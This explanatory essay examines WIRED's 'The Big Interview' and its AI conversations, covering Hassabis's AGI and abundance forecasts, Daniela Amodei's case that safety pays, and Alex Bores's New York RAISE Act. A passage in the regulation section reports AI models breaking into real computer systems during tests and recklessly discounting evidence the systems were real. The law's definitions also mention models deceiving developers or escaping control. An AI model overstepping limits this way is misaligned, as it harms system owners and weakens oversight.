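# WIRED's "The Big Interview" and its conversations about AI

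## What the series is and how its interviews are made

WIRED is an American magazine and website about technology and its effects on politics, business, science and culture. It started in 1993 and belongs to the publisher Condé Nast. "The Big Interview" is its series of long question-and-answer conversations with prominent people. An installment can be an edited article, a conversation on a stage in San Francisco or, since August 2025, an episode of a podcast with the same name.

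Many installments are about artificial intelligence, and the guests include people who build it and people who want to restrain it. Among them are Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind; Daniela Amodei, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic; Lisa Su, who heads the chipmaker AMD; and Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who led the effort to pass an AI safety law there.

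### Page, stage and podcast

The written interviews came before the live ones. The events calendar GarysGuide listed the first stage event for Tuesday 3 December 2024 at The Midway, an event hall in San Francisco, and described it as an "iconic" series coming to the stage for the first time. The advertised guests included Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia; Mira Murati, who had recently left her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer; the founder of Airbnb; and the film director Zack Snyder. Admission was free, but people had to apply for a place. WIRED said it wanted an audience of leaders, founders and innovators, so many of those watching would come from the same industry as the guests.

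WIRED returned to The Midway on 4 December 2025. The hall's promotional article, *WIRED’s Big Interview 2025 Showcased What Experiential Events Look Like*, is better evidence of the layout and guest list than of the quality of the conversations. WIRED filmed the headline interviews on a main stage, while other rooms held technology exhibits and space for smaller discussions and networking. The article highlights six speakers, three of whom discussed AI. Su, whose company sells the chips AI needs, spoke about computing power. Amodei, whose company sells AI, spoke about why safe AI is good business, and the physician Eric Topol spoke about diagnosis and longevity. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare carries and protects web traffic, spoke about the future of the open internet. The other two were the film director Jon M. Chu and the activist David Hogg.

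The podcast began between the two stage events. WIRED's *Introducing* (2025), published on 19 August 2025, promised a weekly conversation led by Katie Drummond, the magazine's global editorial director, in a style "equal parts geeky, intellectual and goblin mode" ("goblin mode" is slang for being unashamedly scruffy). Episodes come out on Tuesdays in the feed of *Uncanny Valley*, WIRED's existing podcast about the people and power of Silicon Valley, rather than in a feed of their own. On Thursdays the same feed carries a news discussion among WIRED's editors and writers, so subscribers get both the guest's account and the newsroom's own reporting. In late October 2026, for instance, the Thursday team discussed what it saw as the good and bad signs in the documents Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public.

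A second season began on 24 March 2026. Its first four Tuesday episodes run between 40 and 48 minutes (WIRED, 2026). Two of them dealt directly with AI. In one, Luis von Ahn, head of the language-learning company Duolingo, argued that people should still learn languages despite machine translation. In the other, Bores discussed his run for Congress and the pro-AI political committees that had targeted him.

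WIRED's other live events include its first World Fair, a one-day festival in Miami announced for 4 November 2026, with humanoid robots, simulated space missions and live podcast recordings. The programme also covered AI, including a session with Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, on who owns the technology's future.

### The interviewers

Steven Levy, WIRED's editor at large, interviewed Hassabis. He has covered technology since 1982, when he wrote about computer hackers for *Rolling Stone*, and he later worked at *Newsweek* and wrote a book about Facebook. He has also written long profiles of OpenAI and Anthropic. His position is complicated by his seat on the council of the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of books to train AI. He told Camille Bromley of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) in May 2025 that he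 abstained when the council voted because he writes about those companies, but that he thinks they should pay.

Others also contribute to the series. Drummond hosts the podcast and interviewed Bores and von Ahn. Lauren Goode, a senior correspondent, has interviewed Huang over several years and came on the podcast to discuss him when he resigned from Nvidia in November 2026.

Drummond's background is in news. As she recounted in Magazeum's *Champion of a Better Future*, a 2024 conversation, she started at WIRED in 2008 as an intern writing about military medicine for its national security blog, and later ran the digital newsrooms of the media company Vice through its bankruptcy. She took over WIRED in 2023. On her second day, she wrote to her boss at Condé Nast, Anna Wintour, asking to hire a politics team. Her interest in politics carries over into the podcast, where the Bores episode was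 the first of several conversations with candidates in the 2026 elections.

Drummond and Levy approach the largest claim in the field, artificial general intelligence (AGI), differently. AGI means AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. CJR used a slightly more demanding definition, a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. Neither definition sets a test or specifies which humans, so two executives who forecast AGI for different years may be expecting much the same machines. Levy declined to name a year. He said that some people expect AGI in two years, others expect it in ten, and some doubt it will come at all, but that even forty years would be "huge". Drummond, talking to Magazeum, wanted to know why the people who make AI talk about AGI at all and compare their own product to the nuclear bomb.

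Because of this difference in interests, Levy asks guests about the future, and nobody can check their answers for years. Drummond asks about their motives. A practised executive can deflect those questions, but they at least concern things the executive has already said and done.

### What each form does to an answer

An interview that Drummond herself gave shows how much editing can shape the result. When Magazeum asked her whether AI was "bullshit", she said "Wow" and announced that she would answer carefully. The published transcript kept this reaction, which an editor short of space would probably have cut first. Readers can therefore see that the head of a technology magazine found the question delicate. Earlier in the interview, she had mentioned that technology companies are WIRED's biggest category of advertiser.

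A year later she spoke to Oliver Darcy for his media newsletter, Status. *WIRED for the Moment* (Darcy, 2025) is much tidier than the earlier interview. Darcy describes it as lightly edited for style, and one of her replies refers to her "above answer", which suggests that she typed it. In both interviews her main claim is that nobody can "unravel" politics from technology any more. The second doesn't show her hesitating, as the first did, so it gives less evidence about which questions she found hard.

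Written installments of The Big Interview involve the same tradeoff. Editing for length removes repetition and false starts and gives the magazine time to check a guest's facts before publication, but it can also make a guest look more forthcoming than he was. If an executive answers a question only after dodging it twice, the printed version may show one question and one answer.

On stage, nobody can take a remark back. But the interviewer has a fixed amount of time and can't stop to look up a figure, and the guest is performing for the audience as well as answering questions. A joke that gets a laugh can end a line of questioning. If many people in the audience are founders and investors, a chief executive may get a laugh more easily than the journalist pressing him.

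Audio keeps pauses and tone of voice, and forty minutes is long enough to return to a point. But producers can still cut a recording, and a listener is less likely than a reader to go back and notice that a question went unanswered.

### Access, and what it costs

All three forms depend on access, which here means powerful people letting a journalist question them directly. Most of Levy's conversation with Bromley was about how far access has shrunk, and Roush (2025) excerpts that part in *The evolving relationship between tech companies and the media*. In 1984 Levy telephoned Microsoft, said he was coming, and talked to Steve Ballmer and Bill Gates. He recalled that no press officer ever sat in on interviews in those days. His first interview with Steve Jobs was over dinner. Now even the head of a four-person startup may employ a public relations firm that wants to sit in.

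Levy's most extreme example is Mark Zuckerberg, whom he had not interviewed in the five years since his book about Facebook came out. The company told Levy that he had done a fair job and that no one would ever get such access again. Executives once wanted to be on the cover of *Newsweek* or WIRED badly enough to put up with hard questions. Levy thinks Zuckerberg has found that he can reach the public through podcasters who won't press him. One of them asked him where he went to college. The investor Marc Andreessen, who used to talk to Levy often, now has his own podcast and avoids journalists.

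AI companies have been more welcoming. Anthropic let Levy sit in on meetings and interview its chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. Levy says this is because these firms are "involved in something pretty scary" and see an advantage in letting a reporter in, up to a point.

That is also the reason for suspicion, because a company that grants access in the hope of benefiting can withdraw it if it doesn't benefit, and a reporter who hopes to come back has a motive to be less critical. Bromley raised a broader worry with Levy. Some journalists believe that any coverage of AI companies that isn't openly critical promotes the companies' story, and that repeating executives' claims hypes the technology.

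Levy answered that he does not think AI is overhyped, and that anyone who uses a large language model can see this without a press officer's help. When a company gives him access, he gives it a fair hearing, but he also talks to outsiders and critics. The finished piece puts the company's statements on record, so critics can quote them back later. He offered his reporting on Microsoft as an example. The story was largely about the company's success, but he also asked for interviews about its conduct towards the messaging service Slack, which the European Union was investigating.

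His experience with Facebook counts against the crudest version of the worry, since writing a book the company considered fair did not regain him access. But his defence suits a profile better than a question-and-answer interview. A profile includes the executive's critics, whereas a Big Interview has only two voices, so nobody will raise an objection if the interviewer doesn't. The argument about the record still applies, because a chief executive who makes a prediction or a promise in an installment does so publicly and by name, and can be asked about it again.

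Drummond addresses the same worry with a policy for the whole magazine. She told Darcy that WIRED used to be a chronicler of the industry and "too often a champion" of it, and that the industry and political leaders now hold power together and should be covered that way. With AI, she told Magazeum, reporters should feel free to find the technology fascinating and should separately hold its makers to account for the consequences. She was thinking of the early years of Facebook and Twitter, when enthusiasm far exceeded scrutiny and no regulation followed. To support this kind of coverage, she told Darcy, a risky story may pass through three or four editors before it reaches her, and the magazine has its own fact-checkers and lawyers on call all week. She also thinks tough coverage makes business sense. Language models can digest and replace lifestyle articles, she argued, but they cannot do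 original reporting, so people will subscribe for that.

The claim that WIRED has become tougher has outside support. Evan Osnos, introducing Drummond in The New Yorker Radio Hour's *How Big Tech Sets the Agenda in Trump's America*, said that some of the best political reporting on Donald Trump's second term had come from WIRED, and singled out its scoops about Elon Musk's role in the government. But Osnos was praising investigative reporting, which does not need Musk's cooperation. An interview requires the guest to agree, and three or four editors cannot later add a follow-up question that the interviewer did not ask.

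The podcast partly avoids the problem by its choice of guests. Its Tuesday episodes in the weeks around the November elections featured Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, on data centers and AI in schools, and Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is taking Musk's company xAI to court over deepfakes (WIRED, 2026). Such politicians and campaigners want publicity and have no product launch to protect, so WIRED gives up little to get them. They can describe what AI companies have done to other people, but WIRED still has to persuade someone like Hassabis or Su to explain what the companies intend to do next.

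## Demis Hassabis on AGI, jobs and abundance

Levy's interview with Hassabis appeared in June 2025. Hassabis had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, so he could point to a major scientific result when he discussed what AI would do next. He told Levy when AGI might arrive, what it could do for medicine and energy, and why he expected people to still have jobs. He also said that humanity might colonise the galaxy, which other outlets put in their headlines.

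### When AGI might arrive

Hassabis said DeepMind was "dead on track" to build AGI, perhaps within five to ten years, according to Burleigh's (2025) Fortune article, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*. He put the chance of AGI in that period at 50 percent, according to Wilkins's critical piece for the technology site Futurism, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*.

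Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI than some of his rivals do. In an April 2025 interview for TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he proposed testing whether a system could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the 1900s. He complained that others had watered the definition down, sometimes to raise money. Perrigo described the rival version as a system that does economically valuable work better or cheaper than a person. A program could fail the Einstein test and still do most of a junior accountant's work, so jobs could disappear well before AGI as Hassabis defines it arrives.

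### From AGI to radical abundance

"If everything goes well," Hassabis told Levy, the world should enter "an era of radical abundance". He means a future in which AGI has removed many of today's shortages. His remarks to Levy give the outline of the argument, and his TIME interview supplies the mechanism:

1. A laboratory builds AGI, and people stay in control of it and keep it from those who would use it for harm. Hassabis told Perrigo that both control and access were very hard problems, and that nobody could yet put a number on the risk.
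2. AGI solves what he calls "root-node problems", meaning problems whose solution opens the way to many others. His examples for Levy were curing diseases, lengthening healthy lives and finding new energy sources.
3. Fusion, better batteries and new superconductors bring the cost of energy down to "basically zero".
4. Cheap energy ends other shortages. Desalination plants turn seawater into as much fresh water as people need. Seawater also supplies the hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, which opens up the asteroids to mining.
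5. Resources stop being a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what another loses, and a major cause of conflict and inequality goes away.

Each step depends on the one before, and Hassabis gave a probability only for the arrival of AGI. As an illustration, if control, the science, the energy and the other shortages each had an 80% chance of working out once the previous one had, the chance of reaching step 4 would be about 20% (0.5 for AGI × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.2).

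The scientific step has the best evidence, thanks to AlphaFold. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis said that fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 protein structures. AlphaFold added predictions for some 200 million proteins, he said, and about three million researchers use them. Medicine has moved more slowly. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* that in February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company Hassabis also runs, still hoped to start clinical trials of its cancer drugs by the end of the year. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the industry had to stop talking about curing cancer and actually cure it.

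The energy step in Hassabis's argument is less rigorous. Sunlight is free, but solar power still costs money because somebody has to build the panels and the grid. Fusion reactors and desalination plants would also cost money to build. Hassabis acknowledged that the infrastructure for mining asteroids would take decades.

Levy questioned the last step, objecting that the Western world already has "unbelievable abundance" and doesn't distribute it fairly. Hassabis conceded that people had not been good at collaborating, and said that natural habitats were disappearing partly because nobody wants to make sacrifices. NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO Predicts AI-Powered Humanity Will 'Colonise The Galaxy' Starting 2030* quoted him as saying that AI would make things "feel like a non-zero-sum game".

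The reasoning seems to be that people share more readily when they lose little by it. That is plausible for water, since a country with cheap desalination has less reason to fight its neighbour over a river. It is much less convincing for wealth, because Levy was talking about societies that already have plenty and share it unequally, and it isn't obvious why having more would change them. Wilkins was blunter, and asked why technology's richest people don't use their fortunes to bring about abundance now.

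Perrigo had pressed Hassabis on the same point in April, saying that someone would grow rich from those asteroids and that land would stay finite. Hassabis agreed that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it, perhaps with a new political philosophy. He admitted that he hadn't spent much time on the question. Perrigo suggested that citizens had won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour or threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI would take both powers away. Hassabis, who expected AGI in five to ten years, replied vaguely that maybe something better than democracy would evolve.

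### Whether new jobs would follow

Hassabis told Levy that new technology generally creates new jobs that are "actually better", and that AI tools would make workers "a little bit superhuman". History so far supports his claim about jobs. Dario Amodei gave the standard example when he spoke alongside Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. About 80 percent of people once farmed, and as machines took over that work, people moved into factories and later into offices. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, chaired the conversation and brought up the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done.

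The objection from AGI doesn't depend on that fallacy. Even if new work appears, people may not be the ones who do it. A tractor could replace a farmhand but couldn't do the factory job he took next, whereas AGI could by definition do both. That includes manual work, since Hassabis said at Davos that he counts working robots as part of AGI. People might keep some jobs if computing power were so scarce that firms saved it for their most valuable tasks, but those jobs might not pay a living wage.

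Hassabis largely accepts this. He told Perrigo that once AGI can do "many many things", the question becomes whether society can distribute the gains fairly. At Davos he predicted better jobs only for roughly the next five years, and said that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory". So the lesson from history applies only until AGI arrives, which could be in as little as five years by the forecast he gave Levy. Burleigh nevertheless presented Hassabis's remark about new jobs as a rebuttal of the fear that AGI itself would bring a "jobs armageddon".

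Hassabis makes a different and better argument about nurses. "You wouldn't want a robot nurse," he told Levy, because human empathy is part of the care. That could hold however capable machines became, because it depends on what patients want. But the argument applies only to work that customers want a person to do, and perhaps only to part of that work. A patient may want a person at her bedside but not mind if a machine checks her drug doses, and a hospital short of money may not ask what she prefers. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek explores what roles might remain for labour after AGI.

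### Amodei's darker forecast

Burleigh contrasted Hassabis's prediction with one from Amodei, who had said that AI could automate half of entry-level jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

Hassabis and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Amodei told the Davos audience that he might be saying the same thing as Hassabis, only with a shorter timeline. He doesn't deny that labour markets adapt, but he expects AI to improve too fast for people to keep up. He thinks they disagree mainly about how soon AI can write code well enough to speed up its own development.

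Neither had much evidence from the labour market. Minton Beddoes said the studies she had seen attributed the rise in American unemployment to over-hiring after the pandemic. Amodei agreed that AI had had no effect at the time of his forecast. By January 2026 he thought he could see an effect beginning in software, and he expected Anthropic to need fewer junior and mid-level people.

Hassabis's views had also shifted a little. In 2025, by Burleigh's account, he hadn't come across much outcry about AI taking jobs. At Davos he said that AI might start to affect entry-level jobs and internships that year, and that DeepMind could perhaps feel a slowdown in hiring. He advised students to become extremely good with AI tools, which might help them more than a traditional internship. This is sensible advice for one student, but if every student follows it, none gains an edge, and a firm that needs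 fewer juniors will still hire fewer.

Economists outside the companies are less willing to give a figure. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) expect AI to bring major changes to the American economy but call the nature, timing and size of those changes "highly uncertain". They most value policies that would work in several possible futures.

### The galaxy headline

After listing what AGI might solve, Hassabis told Levy, "If that all happens, then it should be an era of maximum human flourishing." He said people in that era would travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, and added, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030."

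Fortune's headline said Hassabis predicted that "we'll 'colonize the galaxy' in 2030". It dropped his "if", changed "should" to "will", and gave 2030 as the year it would happen rather than the year it might begin. It also shortened five to ten years to "just 5 years". A photo caption stated flatly that 2030 "will be" the era of flourishing. Burleigh's article printed the conditional sentences in full, so a careful reader could correct the headline from the text. The headlines at NDTV and Futurism kept the idea of a start in 2030 but also dropped the condition.

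Wilkins calculated that even if AGI arrived within a year and at once produced a ship that could travel at the speed of light, the ship couldn't reach the nearest star by 2030. That star, Proxima Centauri, is more than four light years away, and the galaxy is 100,000 light years across. This rules out Fortune's version of the claim, but it doesn't quite refute what Hassabis said, because an era of space travel can begin long before anyone arrives.

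Still, Hassabis is partly responsible for the headlines, because he attached his earliest date to his largest claim when he spoke to Levy. His 50 percent chance of AGI covered the years up to 2035, so for anything to begin in 2030, AGI would have to arrive at the very start of his range and produce results immediately. In April he had told Perrigo that the optimistic picture was ten years or more away.

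### Where Hassabis stood in 2026

Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported that in May 2026 Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 possible. Progress with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had made him more confident that the industry was on the right technical path. But he now expected abundance later than he had before.

| Interview or talk | AGI | Abundance or star travel |
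|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Perrigo | Five to ten years | Ten years or more |
| June 2025, Levy, as quoted by Burleigh | Five to ten years | Beginning in 2030 |
| January 2026, World Economic Forum | Five to ten years | No date |
| February 2026, Lichtenberg | No date | 10 to 15 years |
| May 2026, McDowell | 2030, give or take a year | 10 to 30 years |

Hassabis called the coming year of agents a "practice run" for AGI. He considered Anthropic's model Mythos, which had caught businesses and governments unprepared, a good warning shot. He had also begun saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of a new era that AGI would bring. He told Axios that he chose such provocative terms partly to make governments and economists act.

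Hassabis wanted safety work to speed up, and he welcomed a possible executive order that would require testing before companies release new models. At Stanford, he explained that he didn't expect the laboratories to manage this alone, because a company that takes extra time to make a model safe falls behind one that doesn't. Each company therefore has a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer to go slower.

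In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body as a remedy in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modeled on FINRA, the private regulator that supervises brokers under federal oversight. Laboratories would at first volunteer their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have it running before the end of the year. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

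Such tests would look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would not help people who lose their jobs. In May Hassabis was still complaining that his economist friends weren't taking AGI seriously enough, but his own company had started to work on the problem. *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay by the DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas (2026), evaluated eleven policies for handling the disruption. A DeepMind research paper with the same title compared twenty-four, in scenarios ranging from mild shocks to an economy with almost no human labour. It recommended building on a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a set level.

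Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion, although Amodei began with a gloomier outlook. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), the company identifies the central challenge as sharing the gains widely rather than stimulating growth. If unemployment reached 10 percent, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would prioritize expanded unemployment insurance. If AI left a large share of the workforce without jobs, the company would consider a basic income or giving the public a stake in the profits, though it is less sure of the right answer in that case. Hassabis's July essay also leaves open which economic models would let everyone thrive in a world without scarcity.

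## Daniela Amodei and Alex Bores on regulating AI

Hassabis argues that a lab that takes extra time over safety falls behind one that doesn't. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, was more hopeful about competition when Levy interviewed her on stage in December 2025. She told him that pointing out AI's dangers strengthens the industry and that the market will reward safe AI. She also rejected the Trump administration's claim that regulation is crippling AI companies. In April 2026 Drummond interviewed Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, who wants to rely more on legislation to make AI safe. A political group funded by AI investors was spending millions of dollars to keep him out of Congress.

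### The case against state rules and public warnings

A week after Amodei's interview, Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation," he wrote. He objected that fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate business beyond their borders. He also objected that some laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he thought might make a model give false answers.

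Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But he also wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", and proposed that it leave state child-safety laws alone.

The complaint about fifty sets of rules is reasonable, since a company can't easily run a different model in each state. The claim that regulation was already crippling the industry is harder to believe, because in the same order Trump credited his administration with bringing in "trillions of dollars of investments". His argument is more convincing as a prediction of what state laws might do.

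David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made a more personal attack in October, saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, explained that by "regulatory capture" Sacks meant that Anthropic was playing up threats to win support for rules it was best placed to obey.

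Warnings may also hurt sales. Fortune (2026) offered Dario Amodei the example of airlines, which avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The whole industry then stopped using the word "safe".

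The comparison has a weakness, though. Airlines can keep quiet about safety because governments certify aircraft and investigate crashes, so passengers don't depend on the airline's word. If an AI company stopped talking about danger, its customers would have much less information for judging how safe its products are.

### Whether customers reward safety

Amodei made her argument more fully in a talk at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and businesses dislike risk. She said none of them asks for Claude, the company's AI model, to make more things up or produce harmful answers, and that "it's actually really good for business to be safe."

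For this to work, customers must want safety, be able to tell which products have it, and be willing to pay for it.

There is good evidence that businesses want some kinds of safety. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce closer to Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. But these customers mainly want protection for themselves. A bank suffers directly if Claude leaks its secrets, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop Claude from helping a stranger make a biological weapon, because that would harm the bank no more than anyone else.

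Individual users may reward the wrong thing. Dario Amodei told Kahn that companies selling to consumers tend to make money from attention through advertising, which gives them an incentive to make their products addictive. If he is right, his sister's argument applies to only part of the market.

Customers also find some faults much more easily than others. An office that uses Claude every day will soon notice if it invents figures. But if a dangerous fault appeared once in ten million requests, and each customer made 10,000 requests, about 999 customers in 1,000 would never see it and would think the model safe. Independent safety tests help, and Kahn reported that they supported Claude's reputation for security, but testers can miss rare faults too. Amodei conceded at Stanford that "we don't fully understand at this stage" how serious the risks of the newest models are, and customers can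 hardly be expected to know more than the company that makes them.

Anthropic was selling well, but it is harder to establish whether anyone pays for safety itself. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, against 25 percent for OpenAI, which disputed the figures. Data that the companies gave their own investors showed Anthropic slightly ahead in revenue from businesses building on their models, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

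But Kahn attributed this largely to performance, above all in coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for a new product because its code was "consistently impressive", and Microsoft found Claude better with spreadsheets and presentations. Customers who accepted a weaker model to get a safer one would be evidence that customers pay for safety, but Kahn's examples don't include any.

Price could make matters worse, because Claude cost considerably more than its rivals and several Chinese companies were giving away powerful coding models. Rob Thomas of IBM told Kahn that if his company had built its coding tool on Claude alone, it would probably have gotten the price wrong.

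### Three tests in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Amodei told the Stanford audience that customers "all would love to use it" and that refusing them was uncomfortable. She thought it would be irresponsible to release the model before the necessary software repairs were finished.

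This is good evidence that Anthropic will put off sales for the sake of safety, and evidence against the idea that market demand leads to such restraint, because the customers wanted the model sooner. Amodei said that safety and revenue had been completely aligned "until pretty recently" and that the tension was now about time, which brings her close to Hassabis's view. The delay was also fairly short, since by 9 June Anthropic had released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. And because waiting does the least harm to a company that is ahead, the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a rival were already selling an equally capable model.

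Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

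Customers using Claude for ordinary work couldn't have detected any of this. They learned of it because Anthropic published it, which supports Amodei's case for candour but also shows how much the market depends on what companies choose to reveal. To tell whether customers rewarded or punished the company, we would need to know who left, who stayed and why, which the disclosures don't show.

In October CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena can obtain internal records that customers can't demand, so the investigation may partly make up for their lack of information. But it doesn't establish that either company broke the law. It also doesn't show that Anthropic suffered for being open, since OpenAI received a subpoena too.

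### What the New York law requires

Bores is a computer engineer who worked for the data company Palantir and has said he left over its work on immigration enforcement. WIRED alluded to his industry background by titling his conversation with Drummond, released on 14 April 2026, "Silicon Valley Is Spending Millions to Stop One of Its Own".

His law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul, after demanding changes, signed it on 19 December, about a week after Trump's order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called her proposal a complete rewrite, though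 legislative leaders strengthened it before she signed. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed the final amendments, which bring the law largely into line with California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The strictest requirements apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including any part outsiders played in them. About every three months, they must also send a new state office a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

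A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The law mostly turns a company's own safety promises into duties, because the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework. Private citizens can't sue under the act, and it doesn't require anyone to get a model approved before release. The penalties are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Kahn reported that Anthropic was heading for revenue of nearly $10 billion a year, so the maximum first penalty would cost it about an hour's sales.

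The revenue threshold weakens Sacks's accusation, because a law with that threshold would do little to hurt small rivals. It burdens Anthropic and competitors of a similar size most, and a start-up that simply uses another company's model has no duties under it. But the legislators noted in the text that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so Anthropic gives up little by supporting the law.

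Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by tampering with a model, stealing one or losing control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

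The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably wouldn't have qualified even if the law had been in force, because Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing. When an incident does qualify, the report goes to the state and is exempt from public records requests. From 2028 the state office will publish only anonymised totals, so customers won't learn from them which company had the problem.

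### The money for and against Bores

Most of the money in the race came through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The backers of Leading the Future, the super PAC opposing Bores, include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Marc Andreessen and Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. The group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. At the time, that meant waiting for a Congress that had stalled while states kept passing laws, as Marc Levy (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

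Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, suggested another motive to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He thought the spending was partly a warning to other politicians that they would become targets if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores feared the same thing, and a week before the vote he argued in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026) that the race would show every other politician "whether AI can be checked at all".

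By then Bores was no longer short of money. Rogelberg put the final spending at $19 million for him and $8 million against him. Public First Action, which Anthropic backs, was among the groups supporting him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged $3.5 million. Fortune (2026) counted five commercials in one break during a televised debate, and three were about Bores. An AI-backed group had paid for the one that called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

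Bores, whom Anthropic's allies supported and Leading the Future helped to defeat, lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Lasher told his supporters that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company, then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

It isn't clear that the money changed the result. Lasher was already the favourite, and he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Voters may also have been thinking about other issues. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. This doesn't rule out the deterrent effect that Kovacevich and Bores described, but detecting it would require counting the bills that other politicians decided not to introduce.

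### Relying on customers or on law

Amodei and Bores disagree less than a contrast between market and law suggests. At Stanford she said that "sensible regulation" had to play a part. She argued that companies see how people misuse their models, while regulators know how to write enforceable rules. Anthropic had also endorsed California's law. Jack Clark, its head of policy, told Kahn that the company would prefer federal rules but that the technology was advancing whether or not Congress acted.

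Still, if customers reliably rewarded safety, Anthropic would have less reason to spend money electing people who want to require it. The company may doubt that the market will be enough, especially now that safety means delay. Sacks would say that it wants rules that suit it. Its spending on Bores fits both explanations. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of good faith, and the New York law isn't clearly such a rule.

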